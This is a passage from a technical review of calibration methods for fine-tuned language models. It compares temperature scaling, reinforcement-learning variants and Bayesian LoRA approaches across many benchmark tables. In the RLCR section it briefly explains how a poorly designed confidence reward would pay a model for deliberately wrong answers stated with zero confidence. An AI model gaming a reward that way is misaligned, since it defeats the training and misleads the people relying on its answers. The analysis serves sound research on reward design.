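Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, build a more flexible kind of temperature into the training loss. Their method, CALM, gives each token $i$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_i$ and shift $l_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau_i + l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau_j + l_j)}$$

Training uses two loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the model to give the right answers with the current temperatures and shifts. The outer loop adjusts those settings to raise the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out inputs, which don't need labels.

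The outer loop should also keep the model good at its task. Calculating exactly how the best weights depend on the settings would require inverting an enormous matrix of second derivatives. CALM instead takes 20 ordinary training steps to estimate how far the current weights are from the best ones. It then updates the weights and settings together to raise entropy and reduce that gap.

Entropy is highest when the model gives every option equal probability, so maximising it doesn't by itself lead to calibrated answers. Jin and colleagues argue that an overconfident model may become well calibrated before it reaches that point. How close it gets to equal probabilities depends on settings such as the learning rates. They chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level.

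For the out-of-domain test, they trained four chat models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses. They then tested the models on a mixture of questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OBQA and ARC-Challenge. All figures are in percent.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu 3) | 17.8 | 25.1 | 10.5 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
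| Vicuna 7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 8.8 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 8.2 | 59.8 | 51.6 |

CALM improved the calibration of all four models, although Mistral lost eight points of accuracy. The results for Llama and Mistral also varied widely across three training runs. Mistral's ECE averaged 14.9%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and Llama's averaged 11.0%, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points. The results don't separate chemistry and physics from other subjects.

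Temperature scaling worsened the calibration of Llama and Vicuna because the temperatures fitted on Alpaca were 0.53 and 0.85, which raised confidence. The temperatures were 2.18 and 1.42 when fitted on questions like those in the test. Ruling out temperatures below 1 would have prevented this damage. When fitted on the test-like questions, temperature scaling reduced ECE to between 2.2% and 5.9% and beat CALM on all four models.

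CALM may also have had an advantage in the out-of-domain test. The ECEs listed for the selected settings match the final results exactly, which suggests that Jin and colleagues used the test questions to choose between settings. A temperature chosen on those questions would have done much better than one fitted on Alpaca.

### Reinforcement learning and final answers

The models so far answer with a letter straight away. Reasoning models first write out their working, and developers usually train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each reward $r_i$ with the group:

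$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 24 of 32 responses are right. Each right response then gets a value of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, and training makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A wrong response given with 99% confidence gets the same value as one given with 40% confidence.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon compared this with plain fine-tuning on the answer letters in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA and used OBQA as the unfamiliar test. They used the probability of the final letter as the measure of confidence. The figures are ECE in percent, and the last row shows their own correction, described below.

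| Training | CommonsenseQA, 1.7B | 4B | 8B | OBQA, 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 21.0 | 16.8 | 19.0 | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.4 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.4 | 17.0 | 14.8 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Corrected reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Reinforcement learning led to higher accuracy than plain fine-tuning, but also to higher ECE on both tests at every model size. It did reduce ECE compared with the untrained model, mainly because more answers were right. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, the confidence ceiling was 97.4% before training and 98.1% after reinforcement learning, while plain fine-tuning lowered it to 75.9%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, where reinforcement learning raised accuracy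 from 21.4% to 36.3% and lowered ECE from 48.1% to 35.1%, which leaves the ceiling at about 70%.

Three things may explain why plain fine-tuning improved calibration here, although it causes overconfidence elsewhere in this research. The training was much shorter, with five passes through 500 questions, or about 80 steps of 32 questions. The starting models were already very overconfident. OBQA was also an easier test than usual because the prompts included the relevant science fact.

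### Why the final letter carries no doubt

Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the fact that a reasoning model's final letter only repeats a conclusion the model has usually already reached in its reasoning. The letter's probability then reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an option, and is a weak indicator of whether the reasoning is right.

After a model had picked one answer with nearly full confidence, they tested this by replacing its reasoning with text from another question that led to a different letter. On CommonsenseQA, the model switched to the new letter in 92% to 99% of cases, again with close to 100% confidence.

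Reinforcement learning is also limited by how rarely models produce doubtful responses. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each CommonsenseQA question from the untrained models, and in at least 97.6% of them the model gave the final answer letter a probability above 99%. Even a reward for suitable doubt would therefore have had almost no doubtful responses to reinforce.

Their correction therefore changes the letter's probability directly. GRPO still trains the reasoning, but the final letter gets its own cross-entropy loss. The target is 100% on that letter if the answer is right and an even spread over all the options if it is wrong.

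Yaldiz and colleagues report that this lowers ECE by up to nine points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. The largest drop in their main results is 8.4 points, for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA. Accuracy was similar on average, though it fell by almost three points for the 4-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA.

The new loss would still leave some overconfidence even if training minimised it perfectly. Suppose answers reached by a certain kind of reasoning are right with probability $p$ and there are $K$ options. The average target for the chosen letter is

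$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}$$

because wrong answers still have a target of $1/K$. With four options and a 60% chance of being right, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 70%. The excess is small when a model is usually right, as on OBQA, but it would be larger in physics.

### Rewarding honest stated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence after reasoning and include that number in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

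$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. For an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

This is highest when the stated confidence equals $p$, and it increases with $p$, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and an accurate confidence. Without the first term, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn a perfect score. Replacing the squared penalty with a logarithmic one would again favor deliberate mistakes in some cases, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would average −0.19, while a deliberate mistake with 0% confidence would score 0.

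Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on six other datasets, including GPQA, which contains graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on the six was 40% before training, 46% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 21% after reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). When they trained on mathematics instead, average ECE on five unfamiliar datasets, including GPQA, was 49% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 25% with RLCR. They acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks often remains high.

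Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its average ECE only from 46% to 39%. The RLCR model had an ECE of 26% even without that analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

Other researchers have had less success with RLCR. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports training Qwen3-14B with a similar reward. Over 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied from 69% to 81%. The settings had little tuning, so this doesn't show that the reward can't work. Stated confidence may have barely changed because GRPO learns from differences between responses in a group, and there is little difference to learn from when they all state about the same confidence.

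*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) provides separate results for unseen science questions. Its method, RLCM, stops the model at several points in its reasoning and makes it answer several times from each. A small network called a probe reads the model's internal state and predicts how often those answers will be right. RLCM then adds a reward for making the probe's confidence much higher at points where most answers are right than at points where most are wrong.

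A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on mathematics and tested on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) are in percent.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Probe | 44.8 | 17.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Probe | 47.6 | 11.0 |
| RLCR | Stated by the model | 37.6 | 56.2 |
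| RLCM | Probe | 47.9 | 10.2 |

With RLCR, the model was right 38% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 94%. This is much worse calibration than Damani and colleagues report on average, perhaps because the starting model had already been through extensive reasoning training.

RLCM had the lowest ECE, but its reward may have contributed little. When Liaoyaqi Wang and colleagues used a probe's confidence estimates instead of the model's stated confidence, ordinary reinforcement learning came within one percentage point of RLCM. That difference is small given that, on 198 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 8% by chance.

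## Which method narrows the gap most, and at what cost?

Temperature scaling works best overall on the college exams and needs the fewest resources. Averaged over chemistry, physics and all five Qwen3 models, it lowers ECE from 26.5% to 14.5%. Laplace-LoRA does slightly better for the three larger models, but it needs much more memory and can make calibration much worse on familiar questions. BLoB does best for the smallest model. These rankings come mainly from one benchmark and partly change with another model or another team's settings.

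### Nine methods in one code base

In most papers, the researchers proposing a new method also run the older methods they compare it with. Samplawski and colleagues built a shared code base, Bayesian Adaptation Gym, to make such comparisons fairer. It trains the same Qwen3 models for every method, with rank-8 adapters on the same layers and 5,000 steps of four questions each. Methods that average over random draws use ten draws per question, and each result is the mean of four training runs. Settings specific to one method come unchanged from its original code.

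Four of the benchmark's five authors also developed ScalaBL, so they had no obvious reason to favour temperature scaling. The figures below are ECE in percent after training on OBQA.

| Method | Chemistry, 4B | Chemistry, 8B | Chemistry, 14B | Physics, 4B | Physics, 8B | Physics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.1 | 18.2 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.0 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 12.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
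| Ensemble of ten | 19.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | 18.2 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 12.8 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| BLoB | 14.8 | 13.9 | 22.5 | 17.1 | 22.3 | 21.9 |
| ScalaBL | 11.4 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 19.7 |
| TFB | 15.6 | 15.1 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 23.8 | 20.4 |

On physics questions, temperature scaling and Laplace-LoRA both brought the largest model's ECE down to about 14%, while BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB left it between about 20% and 22%. Laplace-LoRA's lead in physics at the two smaller model sizes is uncertain, because its ECE varied by 5.6 points between training runs at both sizes. On chemistry questions, BLoB lowered the largest model's ECE by less than two points compared with plain fine-tuning.

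The order changes at 0.6 billion parameters, where BLoB had the lowest ECE in both subjects. Its ECE was 11.8% in chemistry and 16.1% in physics, compared with 15.2% and 19.3% for temperature scaling. Part of its lead in physics came from higher accuracy, 31.5% compared with 27.2% for temperature scaling, a difference of about four questions on this exam.

Each exam is so short that luck can decide close comparisons. Averaging over all five college subjects reduces this effect somewhat. The next table gives these averages in percent.

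| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30.6 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 26.0 | 23.3 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 22.2 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| BLoB | 13.7 | 16.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| ScalaBL | 14.8 | 14.3 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| TFB | 21.2 | 15.8 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 15.2 |

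Temperature scaling is never more than 1.2 points behind the best method. ScalaBL comes second overall and beats BLoB at every size except the smallest. Laplace-LoRA looks worse for the largest model when biology is added to chemistry and physics, because it raised ECE in biology from 10.4% to 15.9%. The model answers nearly nine in ten biology questions correctly, so greatly reducing its confidence there does more harm than good.

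### Why other papers give a different order

Two other teams compared several of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows their chemistry results, as ECE in percent, next to those for Qwen3 8B.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, Samplawski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Shi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.2 | 32.5 | 28.7 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 9.8 | 14.5 | 11.7 |
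| BLoB | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.2 |
| TFB | 15.1 | 14.6 | 17.8 |

Laplace-LoRA has the lowest ECE in all three columns, though only by a tenth of a point in the second. TFB has a lower ECE than BLoB in the experiments of Shi and colleagues, who developed TFB, but a higher one in the other two columns.

Differences in training explain some of this. The two Llama teams used the same model and training questions, but Shi and colleagues trained for longer and with twice the maximum learning rate. Their plain adapter was more overconfident in chemistry, so there was more overconfidence for a correction to remove. They also applied Laplace-LoRA to an adapter trained with weight decay, while the Qwen3 experiments applied it to the plain adapter.

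TFB's search for the right amount of noise also started from a different range. On OBQA, Shi and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 0.015 and settled on an average of about 0.004 for the plain adapter. The Qwen3 experiments started from a much wider range, up to 0.2. If that search also stopped after five steps, it could not have tried any value below about 0.007, and it may have ended with too much noise or too little.

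Different amounts of noise, the explanation suggested earlier, can't account for every result. Shi and colleagues found almost the same average noise for their plain and weight-decay adapters (0.0038 and 0.0039), yet TFB helped the plain one much more in chemistry. That difference must come from the adapter itself or from luck.

"Ensemble" refers to different methods in different studies. Shi and colleagues trained three adapters and averaged their scores, while Samplawski and colleagues trained ten and averaged their probabilities.

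Copying settings from the original code is fair in one sense, but it may disadvantage some model sizes. Earlier work mostly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the settings may not suit a model half or twice that size. This could partly explain BLoB's poor chemistry result with 14 billion parameters.

Temperature scaling is missing from both Llama comparisons. Shi and colleagues wanted every method to have the same information, and temperature scaling needs extra labelled questions. It had 500 of these in the Qwen3 experiments, which may explain some of its lead there. Fitting a temperature on top of BLoB or ScalaBL with the same questions would be a useful test, but none of the nine methods does this.

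### Is there too little to learn from OBQA?

Samplawski and colleagues doubt that experiments on OBQA can show how useful Bayesian methods are because, they argue, fine-tuning barely improves accuracy on the dataset. They illustrate this with ARC-Challenge, where accuracy rises by less than a point, and report the same pattern for OBQA. Either the model had already learned the material, or training on these questions does little to help it answer new ones. Bayesian fine-tuning then mostly becomes "a very expensive and complex in-distribution calibration process".

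On OBQA itself, all nine methods have an accuracy between 91.9% and 92.5% with Qwen3-8B. Temperature scaling's ECE is within 0.6 points of BLoB's at every model size, so a user would gain almost nothing on OBQA from choosing BLoB, the more complicated method.

The criticism is less convincing for college chemistry and physics, where the six remedies in the first table differ by as much as 17 points, so the test does separate them. The high score of a method that needs little compute is a finding about the methods and isn't evidence that the test is bad.

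More headroom doesn't necessarily help Bayesian methods either. Circuit Logic and SymbolicRegressionQA both have plenty, but plain fine-tuning already led to good calibration on them. For the 8-billion-parameter text model on Circuit Logic, ECE was 2.7% with plain fine-tuning, 1.8% with temperature scaling and 3.2% with BLoB. Laplace-LoRA, ScalaBL and TFB raised it to between 5.5% and 7.6%. On SymbolicRegressionQA, BLoB had the lowest ECE, but it was only half a percentage point lower than with plain fine-tuning. The model has a lot to learn on these tasks and enough data to learn it, which leaves little overconfidence to correct.

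### Where Bayesian methods help more

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian methods help most when training data are scarce and the base model knows little about the task. Their main evidence on scarcity is the Winogrande experiment with four training set sizes. The figures are ECE in percent for Qwen3-8B.

| Training questions | Plain | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
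|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 26.4 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 23.1 |
| 640 | 22.7 | 12.6 | 19.8 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 12.5 | 19.9 |
| 2,558 | 17.0 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 14.0 |
| 10,234 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

BLoB lowered ECE by 10 to 14 points with each of the three smaller training sets and by less than two points with the largest. It was also one to two points more accurate than plain fine-tuning with the smaller sets. TFB lowered ECE much less with 160 training questions, probably because the model had learned them so well that the search had little room to add noise.

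To get its seemingly competitive results in the table, temperature scaling used a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions, almost 190 times as many as the 160 in the smallest training set. This was a large advantage, and an unrealistic one, because anyone with that many labelled questions would train on more than 160 of them. BLoB used none of the extra questions and still had a lower ECE at every training-set size. This is much stronger evidence for a Bayesian method than anything in the OBQA results.

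The benefit depends on the size of the model, though. After training on 640 questions, the smallest Qwen3 model had an accuracy of 50.1% with BLoB, about the same as guessing, and 57.4% with plain fine-tuning. The BLoB model had learned essentially nothing, and its ECE was only 1.6% because its confidence was low too. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, BLoB and ScalaBL again lost several points of accuracy. When Xiang and colleagues ran ScalaBL on Llama 3.1 8B, it also had a low ECE but much lower accuracy, and they suspected that it had underfitted the training data.

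The base model lacks the knowledge needed for MathVerse. Plain fine-tuning gave the 8-billion-parameter image model an accuracy of 51.3% and an ECE of 43.9%. BLoB raised accuracy to 56.9% and ScalaBL to 58.4%, and both also raised it at the two smaller model sizes. Temperature scaling can't raise accuracy because it never changes an answer, but its ECE was lower, at 9.7%, compared with 17.1% for BLoB and 15.3% for ScalaBL. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE, 6.9%, but didn't improve accuracy.

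Samplawski and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty can help choose which questions to label, a procedure called active learning. They started with ten random questions from SymbolicRegressionQA, trained an adapter, and used it to pick ten more from a random sample of 1,000. They then trained a new adapter on the larger set and repeated the process. With Bayesian methods, they chose the questions on which different draws of the adapter disagreed most. With plain fine-tuning and temperature scaling, they chose those with the most evenly spread probabilities.

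All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA gave better probabilities on new questions, and ScalaBL did especially well. This is promising for people who have to pay for each label. But the experiment changes both how the questions are chosen and how the model is trained on them. BLoB and ScalaBL already have better calibration on small training sets, so they might have done better even with randomly chosen questions.

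### Computing costs

The methods differ more in cost than in calibration. The table compares each with plain fine-tuning.

| Method | Extra data | Extra work before use | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled held-out questions | Fit one number | One pass |
| Ensemble of ten | None | Nine more training runs | Ten passes |
| Laplace-LoRA | None | Estimate curvature | One pass plus gradients |
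| BLoB, ScalaBL | None | Slightly more complex training | Ten passes |
| TFB | None | Search for the noise level | Ten passes |

A pass means running the whole model once. Shi and colleagues timed TFB on about 7,200 test questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The model took 118 seconds with plain fine-tuning and 1,114 seconds with TFB using ten draws, more than nine times as long. The extra time hardly matters for one exam, but it would for a service that answers millions of questions. Memory use barely changes, because the passes run one after another.

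Adding noise only to the last layer avoids most of the delay, because the model can reuse the computation from all the earlier layers. Shi and colleagues cut the time to 182 seconds this way, and ECE on familiar questions was 1.1% whether the noise was in the last layer or throughout. Xiang and colleagues found slightly worse calibration in chemistry, where ECE was 18.8% with noise in the last layer and 17.8% with noise throughout. Their own method, PoLAR-VBLL, also confines uncertainty to the last layer and answers questions about ten times faster than BLoB.

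Laplace-LoRA's main drawback is its memory use. For every test question, it needs gradients as well as an ordinary forward pass. Samplawski and colleagues found that its memory use grows much faster with model size than that of any other method they tested. It was also slower than plain fine-tuning, though it doesn't run the model ten times.

Training takes a modest amount of compute by comparison. A typical run in the Qwen3 experiments took 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, so an ensemble of ten would take between 50 minutes and a little over three hours. Ten adapters for Llama 2 7B would also need little storage, roughly 100 megabytes at 16 bits per number, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the model.

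TFB saves a lot of time over BLoB only for someone who already has a trained adapter. On OBQA, Shi and colleagues needed 2,692 seconds for plain fine-tuning, 3,257 for BLoB and as little as 487 for TFB's search. If the adapter has to be fine-tuned first, TFB's total rises to 3,179 seconds, almost the same as BLoB's.

### Choosing a method

Someone with a few thousand labelled questions should hold some back for temperature scaling, because training on slightly fewer questions reduces accuracy very little. On Winogrande, each fourfold increase in training questions raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by four to five points, so giving up a tenth of the questions would lower it by roughly 0.4 points if the trend is smooth.

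With only 160 questions, a tenth is 16, and a model that gets 28% of them wrong would make four or five mistakes, too few to fit a temperature reliably. BLoB or ScalaBL is then a better choice, at least for models with 4 billion parameters or more. Accuracy should be checked against a plainly fine-tuned model, since a model can have a low ECE without having learned the task.

TFB suits someone who has a finished adapter but no labelled questions, because its search can use the model's own answers as labels. The last-layer version is the sensible one to try first, though it will probably remove less overconfidence on hard questions than temperature scaling.

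Laplace-LoRA makes most sense for a larger model that will mainly answer questions harder than its training set, on hardware with spare memory. Even then, a temperature set somewhat above the fitted value could reduce confidence by a similar amount with almost no extra computation or memory, though choosing it well would require labelled questions from the harder subject.

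## After correction, do the probabilities tell a user anything?

After temperature scaling, the larger Qwen3 models' probabilities in chemistry and physics are more informative than one perfectly calibrated confidence applied to every answer. For the two smallest Qwen3 models in physics, and for Llama 3.1 8B in one set of experiments, the corrected probabilities are about as good as that single number. A more direct test would check whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, but no such results seem to be available for OBQA-trained models on the college exams.

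### Calibrated but useless

Suppose a model gets 66 of 100 physics questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 66%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The table compares this with two other ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers. In each case, the other three options share the remaining probability equally.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | NLL |
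|---|---|---|---|
| 66% for every answer | 0% | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 30% for 40 (12 right) | 0% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 99% for right answers, 98% for wrong ones | 33% | 1.00 | 1.71 |

AUROC, the measure of separation used earlier, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can have a perfect AUROC and very poor calibration, as in the last row. NLL and the Brier score depend on both calibration and separation.

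A useless correction can therefore look good when researchers report only accuracy and ECE. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial corrections can appear to be state of the art unless researchers also report a measure such as NLL.

### Selective answering

One practical use of confidence is selective answering, in which the model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and a person handles the rest. The share of questions the model answers is called coverage. In the second row of the table, a threshold of 50% gives a coverage of 60% and raises accuracy from 66% to 90%. If the model has the same confidence in every answer, any threshold accepts all the answers or none.

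*Generating with Confidence* (2023) measures this with an accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy changes as the model withholds more of its least certain answers. The area under this curve is easier to interpret than AUROC and also works when answers can be partly right.

When confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well, a user can tell which answers to reject first, but choosing a threshold in advance also requires calibration. Qwen3-14B's average confidence on physics questions may have been as high as 94% after plain fine-tuning, so a user who accepted every answer above 80% would probably have accepted most of the wrong ones.

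### Are the corrected probabilities better than a constant?

Two simple rules provide reference points. Giving each of four options 25% yields an NLL of 1.39 and a Brier score of 0.75. A better rule gives the model's pick a constant confidence equal to its accuracy $a$ and splits the rest evenly, which yields

$$\text{NLL}_{\text{constant}} = -a\log a - (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{3}$$

At 45% accuracy, this is 1.29. A user would need to know the model's accuracy on an unfamiliar subject to apply the constant rule there, but the rule shows how well a model can do with calibration alone.

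Shi and colleagues report the following NLLs for Llama 3.1 8B. The constant rule uses the plain model's accuracy, which is 45.8% in chemistry and 42.4% in physics.

| Method | Chemistry NLL | Physics NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.91 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of three | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| TFB | 1.39 | 1.49 |
| 25% for every option | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| BLoB | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Constant rule | 1.29 | 1.31 |
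| Laplace-LoRA | 1.27 | 1.28 |

The corrections removed most of the plain model's excess NLL over an even spread, but only Laplace-LoRA beat the constant rule, and three percentage points of extra accuracy would explain its lead. The probabilities may still be informative, because remaining miscalibration also raises NLL and could obscure any useful information in them. Xiang and colleagues' PoLAR-VBLL reached an NLL of 1.16 in chemistry with the same model. The constant rule would need an accuracy of about 57% to match that, so the probabilities were informative unless the model was that accurate.

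The larger Qwen3 models do much better. The next table compares temperature scaling with the constant rule, using Samplawski and colleagues' results.

| Parameters | Chemistry, constant rule | Chemistry, temperature scaling | Physics, constant rule | Physics, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.28 | 1.21 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| 4 billion | 1.01 | 0.76 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
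| 8 billion | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.97 |
| 14 billion | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.75 |

In physics, temperature scaling is slightly worse than the constant rule for the two smallest models and clearly better for the other three. With temperature scaling, Qwen3-14B beats the constant rule by 0.26. Even if that difference had a standard deviation of 1 across questions, its average over 100 questions would have a standard error of only 0.1. The model also beats the constant rule in biology, computer science and mathematics, by 0.14 to 0.23.

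BLoB and TFB did less well. In physics, they gave Qwen3-14B NLLs of 1.11 and 1.12, worse than the constant rule, but Brier scores of 0.50 and 0.48, better than the constant rule's 0.52. Their probabilities were probably informative too, but a few very confident mistakes worsened the NLLs.

Probabilities can also carry very little information about which answers are correct after a large reduction in ECE. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 2-billion-parameter image model from 57.1% to 7.7%. The model's accuracy was 38%, and its NLL was 1.31, compared with 1.35 for the constant rule. A user could have learned from the scaled probabilities that the model was usually wrong, but not much about which answers were wrong.

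### Does the confidence itself separate right from wrong?

A model can beat the constant rule by giving right answers higher confidence or by putting the leftover probability on a good second choice. A good second choice doesn't help a user decide whether to trust the model's pick.

The Brier score allows a rough check of whether a model's probabilities help distinguish its right picks from its wrong ones. If they didn't, its expected score could be no lower than $2a(1-a)$, where $a$ is its accuracy, and would reach that limit only if the second choice were correct every time the pick was wrong. After temperature scaling, Qwen3-14B scored 0.420 in physics, below the limit of 0.446, and 0.393 in chemistry, below the limit of 0.430. Its score was also below the limit in biology and computer science, but slightly above it in mathematics.

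These margins are small for such short exams. But no real model always has the correct answer as its second choice, so the true limit must be higher. Qwen3-14B's confidence therefore very likely separates right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

Temperature scaling probably didn't create this separation. When questions have two options, it never changes which of two questions gets the more confident answer, so AUROC stays exactly the same, but with four options the order can change. For example, if one question's top score is 2 points above the second and 12 above the others, and another question's top score is 3.2 points above all three alternatives, the model's confidence is 88.1% on the first and 89.1% on the second. At a temperature of 2, those figures fall to 72.8% and 62.3%, which reverses the order. Such reversals require quite different patterns of scores, so AUROC should usually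 change little. The plain model's confidence probably already contained most of the useful information, even though its percentages were badly misleading.

### Selective answering on unfamiliar data

Bayesian averaging can change the order more, because noise in the adapter affects some answers more than others. In *Calibrated Adaptation*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) tested whether this helps with selective answering. Their method, Stiefel-Bayes, uses a posterior over adapters whose directions stay at right angles to one another. They trained Llama 2 7B on one dataset and tested it on a related one for each of three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI to SNLI), classifying the sentiment of reviews (Amazon to Yelp), and answering questions about a passage (SQuAD to AdversarialQA). The table shows AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

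| Method | MNLI to SNLI | Amazon to Yelp | SQuAD to AdversarialQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Stiefel-Bayes | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

On SNLI, discarding the 20% of each model's answers with the highest uncertainty left an accuracy of 87.8% with plain fine-tuning, 89.5% with the ensemble and 91.2% with Stiefel-Bayes adapters. Among the answers a user would keep, Stiefel-Bayes adapters gave about 28% fewer errors than plain fine-tuning.

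A temperature-scaled model still gives each answer its own confidence, so Shihab and colleagues are mistaken when they argue that temperature scaling provides no uncertainty signal for individual examples and report no AUROC for it. Its AUROC on the two classification tasks should be close to that of plain fine-tuning, or identical if there are only two options. If so, the Bayesian methods and the ensemble have an advantage over temperature scaling that ECE doesn't show. These shifts are milder than the one from school science to college physics, though. The plain model's ECE was between 10% and 14%, about half or less of most models' ECE in physics.

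Selective answering is harder when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) found that softmax confidence worked well on familiar questions but was too high on unfamiliar ones, so a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question could rank above a right answer to a familiar one. It helped to train a separate model to predict whether each answer was right, even when its unfamiliar training examples came from a different source than the test questions. Someone using an OBQA-trained model for physics might similarly benefit from training such a predictor on labelled questions in another hard subject.

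High uncertainty may mean that a question is difficult rather than unfamiliar. Balabanov and Linander used AUROC to check whether their ensembles were more uncertain about questions from outside the training source. The ensemble trained on CommonsenseQA was more uncertain about outside questions, though the uncertainty scores for the two groups overlapped a lot. But the ensemble trained on MMLU's science and technology questions was more uncertain about new questions of that kind than about social science or everyday questions, probably because the science questions were harder. For a user who wants to avoid mistakes, knowing that a question is difficult may be more useful than knowing that it is unfamiliar.

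### The closest evidence from chemistry and physics

*When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) reports the following AUROC values in chemistry and physics for models that were not trained on OBQA. It uses entropy as the measure of uncertainty.

| Model | Biology | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mistral | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
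| Qwen 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

In chemistry and physics, Mistral tended to assign slightly higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Qwen 72B did much better, but it still assigned higher confidence to the wrong answer in about three out of ten pairs of a right and a wrong chemistry answer. For all four models, AUROC was three to seven points lower on questions that required reasoning than on those that didn't.

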